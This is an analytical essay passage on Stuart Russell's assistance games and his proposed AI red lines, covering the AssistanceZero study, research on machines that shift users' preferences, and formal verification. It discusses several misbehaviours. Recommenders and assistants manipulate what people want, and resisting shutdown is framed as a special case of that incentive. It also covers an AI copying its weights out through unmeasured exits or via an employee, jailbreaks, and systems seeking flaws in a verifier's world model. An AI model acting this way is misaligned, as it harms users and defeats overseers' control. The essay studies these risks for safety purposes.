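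### An assistant that learned from real players

Russell's collaborators have also tried to build the behaviour model from data. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, trained an assistant that helps people build houses in a version of Minecraft. They write, "An accurate human model is essential to produce a value-aligned AI".

Only the player sees a blueprint of the house, so the assistant has to infer the design from what the player does. If the assistant builds the walls too high and the player breaks one block, the assistant should work out the right height and remove the other extra blocks. Each correct change to the blocks earns both of them a point, and each incorrect change loses them one. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance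 games.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which had to learn to guess the goal and act on the guess at the same time. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. After much tuning, its best version built about 7 per cent of the house. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts the goal and the player's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. With the same simulated player, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the player's own building actions from 200 to 158.

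The simulated player is the behaviour model, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions of it. Two were reward maximisers, one of which approximated Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated five people from recordings of 18 sessions. The other three combined this imitation with planning towards the goal, a method called piKL. The table shows four of the eight, with real players for comparison. A lower prediction error means the model more closely predicted what real people did when building alone.

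| Simulated player | Prediction error | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward maximiser, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of all recorded sessions | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation plus planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

If these errors are in natural logarithms, as is usual, the roughly Boltzmann-rational model assigned a typical probability of about 1 in 200,000 to the action a real player took. That is worse than guessing at random among the game's 20,000 or so possible actions. The imitation model assigned a typical probability of about 1 in 7. But the imitation model on its own built too slowly, because its small errors accumulated over a session.

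Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each simulated player and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with reward maximisers did worst, and those trained with players that combined imitation and planning did best. This is direct evidence, from Russell's own group, that the usual assumption about human rationality produces a poor assistant.

Sixteen people also tested the best new assistant. Each person built one house five times, the first time for practice. The other four times, in random order, they built it alone, with the new assistant, with a more conventional assistant that had learned to copy a human helper, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the new assistant 3.1 on average, the conventional one 1.7 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than alone.

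The study shows that researchers can learn a useful model of people's behaviour, including their mistakes, from a small amount of data and use it to solve a large assistance game. But the researchers chose each player's goal by assigning a blueprint to build, so they could see how a known goal led to actions and then apply the model to houses that weren't in the data. This removes Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity by assuming that the players were trying to build the assigned house. That assumption is reasonable for a 20-dollar experiment about toy houses, but researchers can't assign Alice her preferences about work, family and privacy and then record how she pursues them.

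Even in Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues had to decide how rational the simulated player should be. A setting in piKL balances reaching the goal against imitating the recordings. The simulated player built 82 per cent of the house in ten minutes at one value and 65 per cent at another. The researchers chose a value in between because it predicted people fairly well and matched their speed. They could make that choice only because they had measured real players on the same task.

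AssistanceZero thus makes a good behaviour model easier to get in one domain, but it still depends on having one. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test what happens when a player orders the assistant to stop, so the study doesn't show whether a learned behaviour model would keep a machine from overriding people it judges to be unreliable.

They sketch how to extend the method to chatbots. A language model, perhaps trained further on real conversations, would play a person with a task, and another language model, given the task description, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Because the judge has the real task description, the assistant would gain less by fooling the simulated person. The designers would again assign the goals during training, as with the houses. When the assistant then worked with real users, it would interpret them as if they made the same kinds of mistakes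 as the simulated people, and the designers would have to find out how accurate that assumption is.

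## What if preferences change, or the machine changes them?

Each player in the Minecraft study kept one blueprint from start to finish. The standard assistance game likewise represents everything a person cares about as a fixed θ. This does no harm in a short building game, but it is a poor model for a program that books Alice's hotels for the next thirteen years, because her preferences will change in that time, partly as a result of where the program sends her. Russell calls this the *plasticity* of human preferences.

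A program that assumes a fixed θ will misinterpret such a change. Suppose it starts with even odds that Alice prefers guesthouses or resorts, and assumes that she picks the kind she doesn't prefer 10 per cent of the time. She picks guesthouses for her first two trips. The program then books her into several resorts, she gets used to them, and she picks resorts herself for her next five trips. Each of her choices shifts the odds by a factor of nine toward the kind she picked, so the program ends up at 729 to 1 in favour of resorts. It infers that she preferred them all along and made two early mistakes. It can't infer that its bookings changed her preferences, because its model assumes they are fixed.

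Some apparent changes in preference fit a fixed θ. In *If We Succeed*, Russell mentions that researchers have extended assistance games to people who don't know their own preferences. If Alice stays at a resort for the first time and discovers that she likes it, her θ hasn't changed, and she has only learned part of it. But her choices would look the same if she had acquired the taste there, so the program can't tell from them which happened.

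If Alice's preferences can change, designers have to decide whether the program should serve her current preferences or her future ones. They would face this question even if the program had no influence over her, since her preferences can also change as she gets older. A second problem is that a program rewarded for satisfying her future preferences has an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy, and she may not want to become a person who has them.

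### Two later Alices

Suppose the program is planning Alice's trips for the next few years. She prefers guesthouses now and would keep booking them if left alone. If the program books only guesthouses, she will still prefer them later, but if it books resorts at least half the time, she will come to prefer resorts. Each plan therefore gets two scores, one based on Alice's current preferences and one based on the preferences she would have after following it.

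| Plan | Later Alice prefers | Present Alice's score | Later Alice's score | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesthouses only | Guesthouses | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Half and half | Resorts | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Resorts only | Resorts | −10 | 25 | 7.5 |

The best plan is guesthouses only by Alice's present preferences and resorts only by her later ones. Averaging the two makes half and half the best plan, but giving both Alices equal weight is itself a choice. Guesthouses only is best if the later Alice gets less than a third of the weight, half and half is best from there up to about 70 per cent, and resorts only is best beyond that.

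Alice's feedback won't settle which plan is better, because she will later say that the program chose well whether it books only guesthouses or only resorts. After the resorts, she would give the guesthouse plan a score of only 2.

Asking her first doesn't fully protect her either. Present Alice would refuse the resort plan, which is worth −10 to her, but she would accept half and half, which is worth 6. If the program books half and half and asks about resorts again a year later, she will agree. She answers honestly and rationally both times, but ends up with the plan she would have refused at first. The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this because it treats her answer as evidence about a value that doesn't change over time.

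### The human of 2022 and the human of 2035

Russell knew about both problems when he wrote *Human Compatible*, which has a chapter on the ways real people complicate the program. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, credits the book with arguing that a machine built simply to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

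His fullest later treatment is two paragraphs in *If We Succeed*. He finds it hard to explain how anyone could rationally change their preferences, since that makes their future self less likely to do what they now want done. Yet people must do it, because newborn babies lack the preferences of adults. He suggests that people partly learn what to want through something like inverse reinforcement learning, absorbing whatever preferences would explain the behaviour of those around them. If he is right, machines that act around a child will also shape what she wants, whether or not anyone designed them to.

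He then asks which human the machine should help: "H2022, H2035, or some time-averaged H?" Alice's table has the same three choices. He also warns that the machine may subtly alter the environment and so "gradually mold H's preferences" until they are easier to satisfy, and compares this to the way culture and propaganda make people comply with those in power. He doesn't offer a solution. In the same essay, he promises nonnegative value under certain conditions, but they don't include people's preferences staying the same. If preferences can change, the resort plan leaves present Alice 20 points worse off than guesthouses and the resort-loving Alice 23 points better off, so whether the program has nonnegative value depends on which Alice counts.

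In his 2024 talk, Russell called the plasticity of preferences "one of the major philosophical problems" for the program and reported "some progress towards understanding" it. He wanted to avoid machines that satisfy people's preferences by manipulating those preferences, and joked that politicians already do that. He named no paper, but he had co-written two on the subject.

### Recommenders that move their users

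The earlier of these papers, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), addresses the incentive to mould people. It studies feeds built to maximise long-term engagement. Carroll and colleagues argue that, before anyone uses a new recommender, the company should predict how it will change its users, check whether the changes look harmful, and train the recommender to avoid those that do.

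The researchers train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences, and the researchers then simulate how those would develop under a recommender that nobody has yet deployed. They list a few "safe shifts" and treat large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define a good change. The crudest safe shift is no change. Another, which they call the *natural* shift, is how preferences would develop if the feed showed items at random, as a stand-in for having no recommender.

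They tested this on simulated users whose preferences can be pictured as directions on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. The researchers made users choose less randomly when their preferences lay in two other parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their preferences there. They compared short-sighted recommenders, which maximise the next click, with far-sighted ones trained by reinforcement learning. The penalised versions also had to serve users' starting preferences and their natural ones well.

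| Recommender | Engagement | Score by starting preferences | Score by natural preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences toward the same point. Users then happily clicked on items that they would originally have given zero or negative value. The penalty cut engagement by about 30 per cent and mostly removed the problem.

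This is real progress on manipulation, though the penalised recommender was bound to do better on scores it was trained to raise. The users were also simulated, and Carroll and colleagues designed the experiment so that manipulation would be rewarded. The method needs a model of how people choose given their preferences, so the problems with behaviour models apply to it too, although it still worked when the researchers made that model somewhat wrong. When they relied on a learned model of the users both to train the far-sighted recommender and to evaluate it, they estimated the unpenalised version's total score at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. The learned model still ranked the penalised version higher, but its errors favoured the manipulative one.

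The penalty also discourages good changes. A music feed that introduces someone to jazz moves her away from both her starting preferences and her natural ones. The researchers accept this drawback for the sake of caution.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues take up the harder question of whose preferences should count. They start from the *Markov decision process*, the usual model of a series of decisions, which has a single reward function. In their *dynamic reward* version, θ now stands for the person's whole state of mind, including beliefs and moods, and each action can change both θ and the world. Every possible θ has its own reward function, which scores every action, including those the machine takes while the person is in a different state of mind. Present Alice can therefore have an opinion about what should happen to resort-loving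 Alice.

They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single way of behaving is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In their main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or do nothing, which keeps him ordinary or turns him back. At each step, ordinary Bob gives 10 points to doing nothing and −100 to showing the theories, while believing Bob gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to showing them. Each Bob's scores apply whether Bob is ordinary or a believer at that step, so ordinary Bob wants the machine to withhold the theories even if he later comes to believe them.

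Suppose the machine adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30. Converting him earns −100 from ordinary Bob and then 100 twice from believing Bob, for a total of 100, so the machine converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible reward functions, whom the machine can irreversibly switch from the first to the second. If the best long-run average score after the switch is higher than the best without it, a machine that looks far enough ahead will always make the switch.

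Making the machine plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. It does stop the machine from converting Bob, because over the first two steps the loss from converting him is greater than the gain. But a clickbait headline gets a click immediately and loses the reader's trust later, so a machine that considers only the next step will keep using clickbait, while one that looks further ahead will stop.

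Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences is the closest counterpart to the standard assistance game. It seems safer, since the machine then gains nothing by satisfying new preferences. It works for Bob if he starts out ordinary. But if he starts out as a believer and later comes to his senses by chance, the machine converts him back, because he would have wanted that at the start.

A machine that serves a person's initial preferences can also push that person to change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A machine that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates it and rates his life −10 at every step, but the machine goes on encouraging him. Carroll and colleagues point out that such an example can be constructed to make the later self arbitrarily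 unhappy. This is worse for assistance games than Bob's case, because the machine knows the original θ exactly and acts in full accordance with it.

They compare eight objectives in all.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What it allows | What it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converting Bob, given three steps | Influence that doesn't pay for itself |
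| Final reward | The person at the end, for everything | Almost any influence that ends in approval | Very little |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for everything | Keeping Bob a believer; making Derek a poet | Converting ordinary Bob |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the machine | Making Derek a poet | Helping people's preferences improve beyond that |
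| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if preferences develop as they would without the machine | Help that leaves preferences alone | All influence, good or bad |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Clickbait | Plans that take more than one step |
| Privileged reward | One self that designers choose as correct | Whatever that self wants, even becoming someone else | Whatever that self rejects |
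| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Only what every self finds at least as good as inaction | Anything that one self finds worse |

Existing systems resemble several of these. Carroll and colleagues compare engagement-driven feeds to real-time reward. They compare the usual training of chatbots on people's ratings to final reward, because the rater judges an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters or misleads the rater can therefore score well.

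The natural shifts objective resembles the penalty in the 2022 experiments, and Derek's case shows that the objective can still push someone into a life they will hate. The later paper therefore weakens the earlier one as an answer to the problem of changing preferences.

Carroll and colleagues also argue that we can't choose among the objectives by mathematics alone. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, and a machine that can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired she doesn't want to be nudged, but when she is energised she wants to be nudged at all times, including when she is tired. The numbers in her case are the same as in Bob's. Most people would probably let the machine nudge Diana and forbid it to convert Bob, but any rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

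A defender of assistance games could reply that θ could be Alice's considered view of how her whole life should go, including how much weight each of her selves deserves, rather than a list of momentary tastes. That view could stay fixed while her tastes change. The reply is technically sound, because the paper contains a proof that once somebody has chosen a rule for scoring whole histories, including the changes of mind, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a single fixed reward function, to which the existing mathematics applies. But the assistance game requires Alice to know this θ and act on it, and she acts on what she wants at the time. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such an all-things-considered reward function exists, and argue that if it does, no known method could recover it from her behaviour.

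So Russell's report of "some progress towards understanding" was accurate. The paper, which appeared about two months before the talk, made the problem much clearer by showing that the obvious solutions fail, but it made no progress towards a theorem that such a machine is beneficial. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without any theory of changing selves. That is a reasonable hope for building a decent assistant, but nobody has defined "acceptable" well enough to prove anything about it.

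Their examples are tiny and use no human data. This doesn't weaken the negative results much, since one counterexample is enough to show that an objective can go wrong. They also assume that the machine knows every reward function a person could have and how each action changes them. A real machine would have to learn all this, and the ambiguity would remain even if it succeeded.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

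In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues go further and argue that machines shouldn't aim at people's preferences at all, except in narrow tasks. They note that Russell's own book lists preference change as a challenge for the approach, and they don't think a better account of preferences will meet it. Carroll worked on both papers.

Their reason is that people construct preferences from values and reasons, and often construct them differently in different settings. Alice may prefer guesthouses because she values quiet or wants her money to go to local families. If she changes her mind because she learns that a guesthouse underpays its staff, a machine can handle this by estimating what she would want if she were well informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It doesn't help when her values drift, when she deliberately takes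 up a new way of life, or when she adapts to a bad situation because she has no other. In those cases neither set of preferences is better informed. Averaging the preferences she has at different times raises the question of how to weight them, and treats her as a series of separate people.

They also describe a broader version of the incentive to mould people. If an assistant's reward depends on its current instructions and it maximises total reward over time, it has a reason to prefer instructions that are easy to satisfy, and may persuade its user to give them. They call this a *context manipulation incentive* and see resistance to shutdown as a special case, because shutdown moves the assistant into a context where it never receives any reward.

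Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider one remedy, building on work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that leaves gaps in the machine's preferences. Alice's program would rank the ways of serving her in a year when she keeps her taste for guesthouses, and separately rank the ways of serving her in a year when she switches to resorts in March. It would have no preference between the two years, so it would gain nothing by causing or preventing the switch, though it could still cause one by accident. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

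Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly propose replacing "satisfy this person's preferences" with "behave as a good assistant should". A good assistant doesn't presume to be certain what someone wants. It leaves hard choices to her and helps her make informed decisions. It lets her values develop without manipulating or restricting them, and it may refuse to help her harm others. The requirement not to presume certainty comes directly from Russell's program, and they cite the first assistance-game paper for it. They also allow that uncertainty about the objective might remove some dangerous incentives. They reject Russell's goal of satisfying preferences more than they reject his method.

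The proposal handles Alice's case sensibly, since a good human assistant would probably mention the resorts and let her decide. But it lets an assistant support change only through "normatively acceptable" means, and someone has to decide which means those are. Carroll and colleagues had found no obvious way to do that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to negotiate the standards. That may be the right way to settle it, but until the standards are agreed, no one can prove that an assistant meets them.

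Russell has a partial reply. In an appendix to the 2024 paper he co-wrote, Carroll and colleagues concede that reward functions may not be the best way to encode norms, but maintain that they can still encode any behaviour designers want if the reward can depend on the whole history. This is true, so assistance games can keep their notation despite the criticism. But the reply doesn't answer the argument that a person's preferences are the wrong thing to write down in that notation.

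Others were still making this point in 2026. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up the criticism by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and objects that methods for tuning language models still treat people's preferences as uniform and static. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction with a machine partly creates the preferences the machine is supposed to serve. If success means only satisfying the preferences people express, a system that respects their agency can get the same score as one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want. Alice's table is a small example, since both of its extreme plans end in full approval.

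### A guarantee for every self

One of the eight objectives, ParetoUD, does guarantee that no self the person might become is worse off than if the machine had done nothing. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which a way of behaving has if every reward function the person could come to have scores it at least as high as the machine doing nothing. Among the options that qualify, the machine must pick one such that no other option is better for one self without being worse for another. This guarantee is the natural extension of Russell's "nonnegative value to humans" from one fixed person to everyone that person might become.

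It allows very little. If the program does nothing, Alice books guesthouses, which present Alice scores at 10 and resort-loving Alice at 2. Half and half raises resort-loving Alice's score to 18 but lowers present Alice's to 6, so the program may not book it. Resorts only is worse still for present Alice, so the program must leave her bookings alone. If present Alice had given half and half 10 points or more, the program could have booked it. With Bob and Diana, too, the program may only do nothing, which is good for Bob but leaves Diana on the couch.

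Russell's original promise also set only a minimum, but the players in the paperclip game did far better than that. When a person's selves disagree strongly, this version often can't deliver more than the minimum. It also gives a veto to selves who would exist only if the machine had misbehaved. It forbids a plan that ordinary Bob loves if Bob the believer would like it less than inaction.

The guarantee also has demanding conditions. The machine needs a complete list of the people Alice could become, because a self missing from the list has no veto. This is the old problem of a prior that leaves out the truth, applied to Alice's possible selves. The machine must also be able to do nothing, but a news feed has to show something. The 2022 study used a random feed as a substitute, but a random feed influences people too.

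Of the four verdicts, *conceded* fits the guarantee best. By 2019 Russell had granted that changing preferences were a difficulty. The 2024 result, which he co-authored, goes further, showing that a machine that perfectly knows and faithfully serves a person's original preferences can leave that person miserable as judged by their later ones, and that none of eight attempted fixes works in general. How to build a good assistant for someone whose preferences change remains an open problem, which Carroll and colleagues consider worth pursuing. The original theorem still covers choosing a hotel for tonight, because Alice's preferences will change little by bedtime, but it doesn't cover the thirteen years between Russell's two humans.

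## What do the red lines require, and do they escape the objections?

Any guarantee for an assistance game depends on people's preferences, which the machine has to learn and may change while learning them. Since 2023, Russell has also asked governments to require a guarantee that barely refers to preferences. A developer would have to show in advance that its system will not exhibit certain clearly defined behaviours, called *red lines*.

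In his 2024 talk, Russell proposed starting with behaviours that are obviously unsafe, because regulators can define these reasonably clearly, whereas safety in general depends on context and culture. His examples were AI systems that replicate themselves without permission, break into other computers, or advise terrorists on building biological weapons. *AI red lines* (2025), a World Economic Forum article he co-wrote, lists nine possible lines, including these three, and links to examples of violations that had already occurred or that tests had shown to be feasible.

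Russell sets out the proposal more fully in *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*, written after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The blog post *Red Lines* reproduces the article with a critic's comments between the paragraphs. Russell distinguishes unacceptable uses of AI from unacceptable behaviours by AI. Europe's restrictions on face recognition concern uses because they limit what people do with a system. A red line on behaviour applies even when nobody intends harm, as when a chatbot invents a defamatory story about a real person.

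### What a developer would have to show

Russell models the red lines on nuclear regulation. The rules define events such as "core damage", and a plant's operator has to show that the expected time before one happens exceeds a set minimum. The operator does this by working through the combinations of component failures that could cause the event. A regulator can then question the assumptions. For example, if two safety devices each fail one time in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. But if the devices come from the same faulty batch, the rate could be close to one in a thousand.

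Russell wants red lines for AI to be clear enough that someone can either prove a system won't cross them "regardless of its input sequence" or find an input that makes it do so. This is stricter than the standard for medicines, where companies generalise from a sample of patients. The OECD's *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a blog post that doesn't necessarily reflect the organisation's views, explains that sampling isn't enough because people search hard for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a system's safeguards. If a chatbot crosses a line on one prompt in ten million, a test with 10,000 random prompts has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the problem, but anyone can use that prompt once somebody posts it online.

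Russell has sometimes asked for less. In the World Economic Forum article, he and his eight co-authors call formal proof the "gold standard" but allow other approaches, such as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. A developer could make one largely from test results, so how strict the requirement is depends on which standard a regulator adopts.

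Red lines also have to be politically defensible, because Russell expects companies to lobby against them, so he wants them to prohibit behaviours that an ordinary person would find obviously unacceptable. He doesn't want lines that a developer could satisfy with a simple output filter, since one purpose of the rules is to force companies to build systems whose behaviour they can predict.

Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told the US Senate that the red lines are "necessary but not sufficient conditions for safety".

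As a backup in case the proof turns out to be wrong, Russell suggests a detector that nobody can remove and an off switch for use when the system crosses a line. An automatic detector needs an exact definition, which may cover only some of the behaviour that a reasonable person would object to. The blogger objects that detection may come too late. This is a good objection in the case of self-replication, because switching off the original doesn't stop a copy already running in another country. It matters less for defamation, which a company can at least correct.

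### Hardware that refuses unproven software

The blogger also asks why, if a developer has such a proof, it "isn't governing the operation of the AI." Russell's hardware proposal would give the proof roughly that role. Computers today run almost any program they receive unless a virus scanner blocks it. Russell would reverse this with *proof-carrying code*, a technique from the 1990s, so that computers run only programs that come with a proof they can check.

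Someone chooses a policy, for example that a program may never read memory belonging to other programs. The developer then writes the program, finds a proof that it obeys the policy, and ships both. Before running the program, the user's chip checks that every step of the proof is valid and that the proof applies to this exact program. If someone has altered the program, the check fails unless the proof also works for the altered version. The user doesn't have to trust the developer, and no agency has to issue certificates. Checking the proof is easy, even if finding it takes enormous effort. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, puts the size of a checker at a few hundred lines of code.

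Russell suggests that software might also be designed not to run on chips that don't check proofs. People who kept their old hardware would then lose access to new software, which would speed up the switch to proof-checking chips.

A chip can enforce only what the policy defines. The rule "never read another program's memory" is about a program, and mathematicians know how to prove such statements, whereas "never advise on biological weapons" is about what sentences mean to the person reading them.

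### Proving that a system can't copy itself

The OECD post recommends first marking out behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not, then using particular cases to shrink the grey area between them. It treats self-replication as one of the easier lines to define.

A neural network's *weights* are the numbers that determine how it behaves. A system that sends its weights to a rented computer without permission and starts them there clearly crosses the red line, while an engineer who launches a second instance does not. It is less clear whether a system crosses the line by training a smaller imitation of itself or by talking an employee into copying it. Regulators would have to decide each of these cases, but they could do so without knowing anyone's private preferences. They could define permission as an approval signed with a cryptographic key that only certain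 staff hold.

The proof then needs a model of the computers, the network and the people with access, but it may not need a model of the neural network. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte and the hardware limits the system's total output to 1 gigabyte a day. Sending out a complete copy then takes at least 1,000 days, whatever the system's objective and however capable it is. If the weights can be compressed to a tenth of their size, the minimum is 100 days.

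The argument's weak point is its list of exits, which may be incomplete. The argument fails if the building has a second connection that nobody measured, or if an employee carries the weights out on a drive. It also fails if the company has published the weights, because the system then only has to send a short command telling another computer to download them. Russell told the Senate that every copy of an open-source system must register itself and contain code that lets a regulator terminate it. But in the same statement he called it "trivially easy" to remove the guardrails from open-source models, and people could presumably try to remove the termination code too.

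Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors in the model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably respects the line for n steps respects it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 10,000, that minimum is about 90 per cent after 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent after 10,000. The limit on the error rate must also hold for the steps the system chooses. A capable system that gains by crossing the line will look for steps where the model is wrong, so an error rate measured during ordinary use could be far too low.

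### Proving that a system won't help build a weapon

Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum accept that advice on weapons of mass destruction is "difficult to define clearly", because whether advice is effective depends on the user's intent and knowledge. Instructions for growing bacteria in large tanks are routine for a student of industrial fermentation but may be the missing step for someone who already has a dangerous strain. The OECD post would forbid "detailed, actionable assistance" to an "unauthorised user", and regulators would have to define each of those words.

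The modelling is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and conclude that the specification would need a very detailed model of the world, because the harm depends on so many facts outside the conversation. They also consider forbidding only advice that the system *believes* to be harmful, but a developer would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, which is difficult. Someone can also split a harmful request into twenty innocent questions asked from five accounts, and a proof about each conversation doesn't cover the combined answers.

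Designers could avoid modelling the user's psychology by assuming the worst. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that lists everything a person might do without assigning probabilities, so that the proof has to hold in every case. The chatbot would have to treat each user as a possible terrorist who lacks one fact, so the fermentation student would get no answer. That may be acceptable if the forbidden subject is very narrow, but a broad one would make the system useless for much of biology.

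Another option is to draw the red line where it is easier to enforce. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. If regulators supply a fixed list of sequences, the machine only has to compare each order with the list, and nobody needs to know what the customer intends. But the list won't include newly designed pathogens.

### Can anyone produce such proofs?

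Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers can, with enough research, show that an AI system meets a safety requirement if they build three components. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. In the copying example, the specification forbids unapproved copies, the world model covers the company's machines and connections, and the verifier stops any transmission that it can't show to be harmless.

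They argue that testing alone cannot provide strong guarantees. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, another co-author, describes how his group used an automated tool to turn a neural network that had learned to add numbers into ordinary program code. They then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. This shows that some learned algorithms can be proved correct, though addition has an exact definition and Tegmark calls the demonstration a toy example.

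Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for current verification tools. Checking outputs instead of weights avoids this problem, but he argues that the difficulty then becomes showing that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather developers spend the time working out directly which threats worry them and why those threats would or wouldn't happen.

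Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes the same point using the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software was free of certain faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and programming errors account for roughly a fifth of the risk. If verification had removed all those errors, the failure rate would still have been about 40 per cent.

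His main example is the DNA synthesiser. In Dalrymple and colleagues' more ambitious version, an AI system verifies that the risk of harm from any given sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson thinks predicting the harm from a new virus precisely would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells.

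*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues that the model doesn't have to be precise as long as it errs only on the safe side. To show that a virus can't infect people, a verifier would check that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell. This rule would block some useful gene therapies, but applying it wouldn't require predicting anyone's symptoms. This is a strong reply on viruses, provided the model of how proteins interact is reliable, but it doesn't cover every harmful sequence. Dickson had already mentioned gene-editing tools, which insert DNA into cells directly, and Dalrymple and colleagues' own specification includes toxic chemicals.

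Dickson also expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. But short periods can be enough if a simple, trusted controller is ready to take over. When an advanced AI runs a power grid, for example, the verifier only has to check that after the next couple of steps, the backup could still return the grid to safety. For self-replication, however, the verifier has to stop the data before it leaves, because no backup can recall a copy of the AI that already runs on someone else's computer.

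A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* approved of monitoring systems while they run, but called it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Monitoring is still useful with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and a monitor can pick up signs that the model is wrong.

Finally, Dickson asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Proof-carrying code solves part of this problem, because the chip checks the same program it is about to run. It doesn't prove that the manufacturer built the chip correctly, and it doesn't help someone who uses a chatbot over the internet and can't see which program is answering. The reply proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Dickson expects that anything less than continuous physical inspection will be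 inadequate, and doubts that leading AI companies would agree to it.

The two sides agree more about the red lines than their papers' titles suggest. The reply accepts that this approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify safety formally. It lists systems that could escape and self-replicate among the dangers the approach is meant to contain. So even a supporter doesn't expect a proof that a chatbot will never give advice on weapons, but a proof against self-replication is at least a reasonable research target.

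The OECD post concedes that developers "probably" cannot prove that many systems built on large language models will stay within the red lines. If a government enforced the rule strictly, it would keep those systems off the market. Russell accepts this. In the 2024 talk he imagined an aviation industry that had given up on aeroplanes and bred enormous passenger-carrying birds instead. The birds ate the passengers or dropped them in the ocean, so regulators demanded proof of safety, and the breeders had the regulations abolished. His point was that companies chose a technology nobody can make confident statements about, and that this is their problem to solve. That is a fair argument about who should bear the burden, but it makes the proposal depend on governments being willing to block systems whose safety developers can't prove.

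### What happens to the three objections

The table compares what a developer would need for each red line with what an assistance game needs.

| | Assistance game | No unapproved copying | No weapons advice from a chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What people must specify | A prior over preferences, and how preferences lead to choices | What counts as a copy and as approval | What counts as advice, and who may receive it |
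| What they must model | The human, and what each player sees | Computers, networks and staff with access | What users know, intend and can combine |
| What they prove | On average, the human does no worse than without the machine | No output leads to an unapproved copy | No input leads to forbidden advice |
| How a valid proof can mislead | The prior leaves out her real preferences | The model leaves out an exit | An answer that looks harmless turns out to help |

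The red line on copying largely escapes the shutdown objection, at least as Carey stated it. His faulty machine ignored the human because a sign error made it overvalue the risky route. The gigabyte limit holds for that machine and for a working one, because the argument for the limit doesn't depend on the machine's reward function. This is close to what Carey asked for in 2017, a small verified safeguard that works whatever the machine has got wrong about human preferences.

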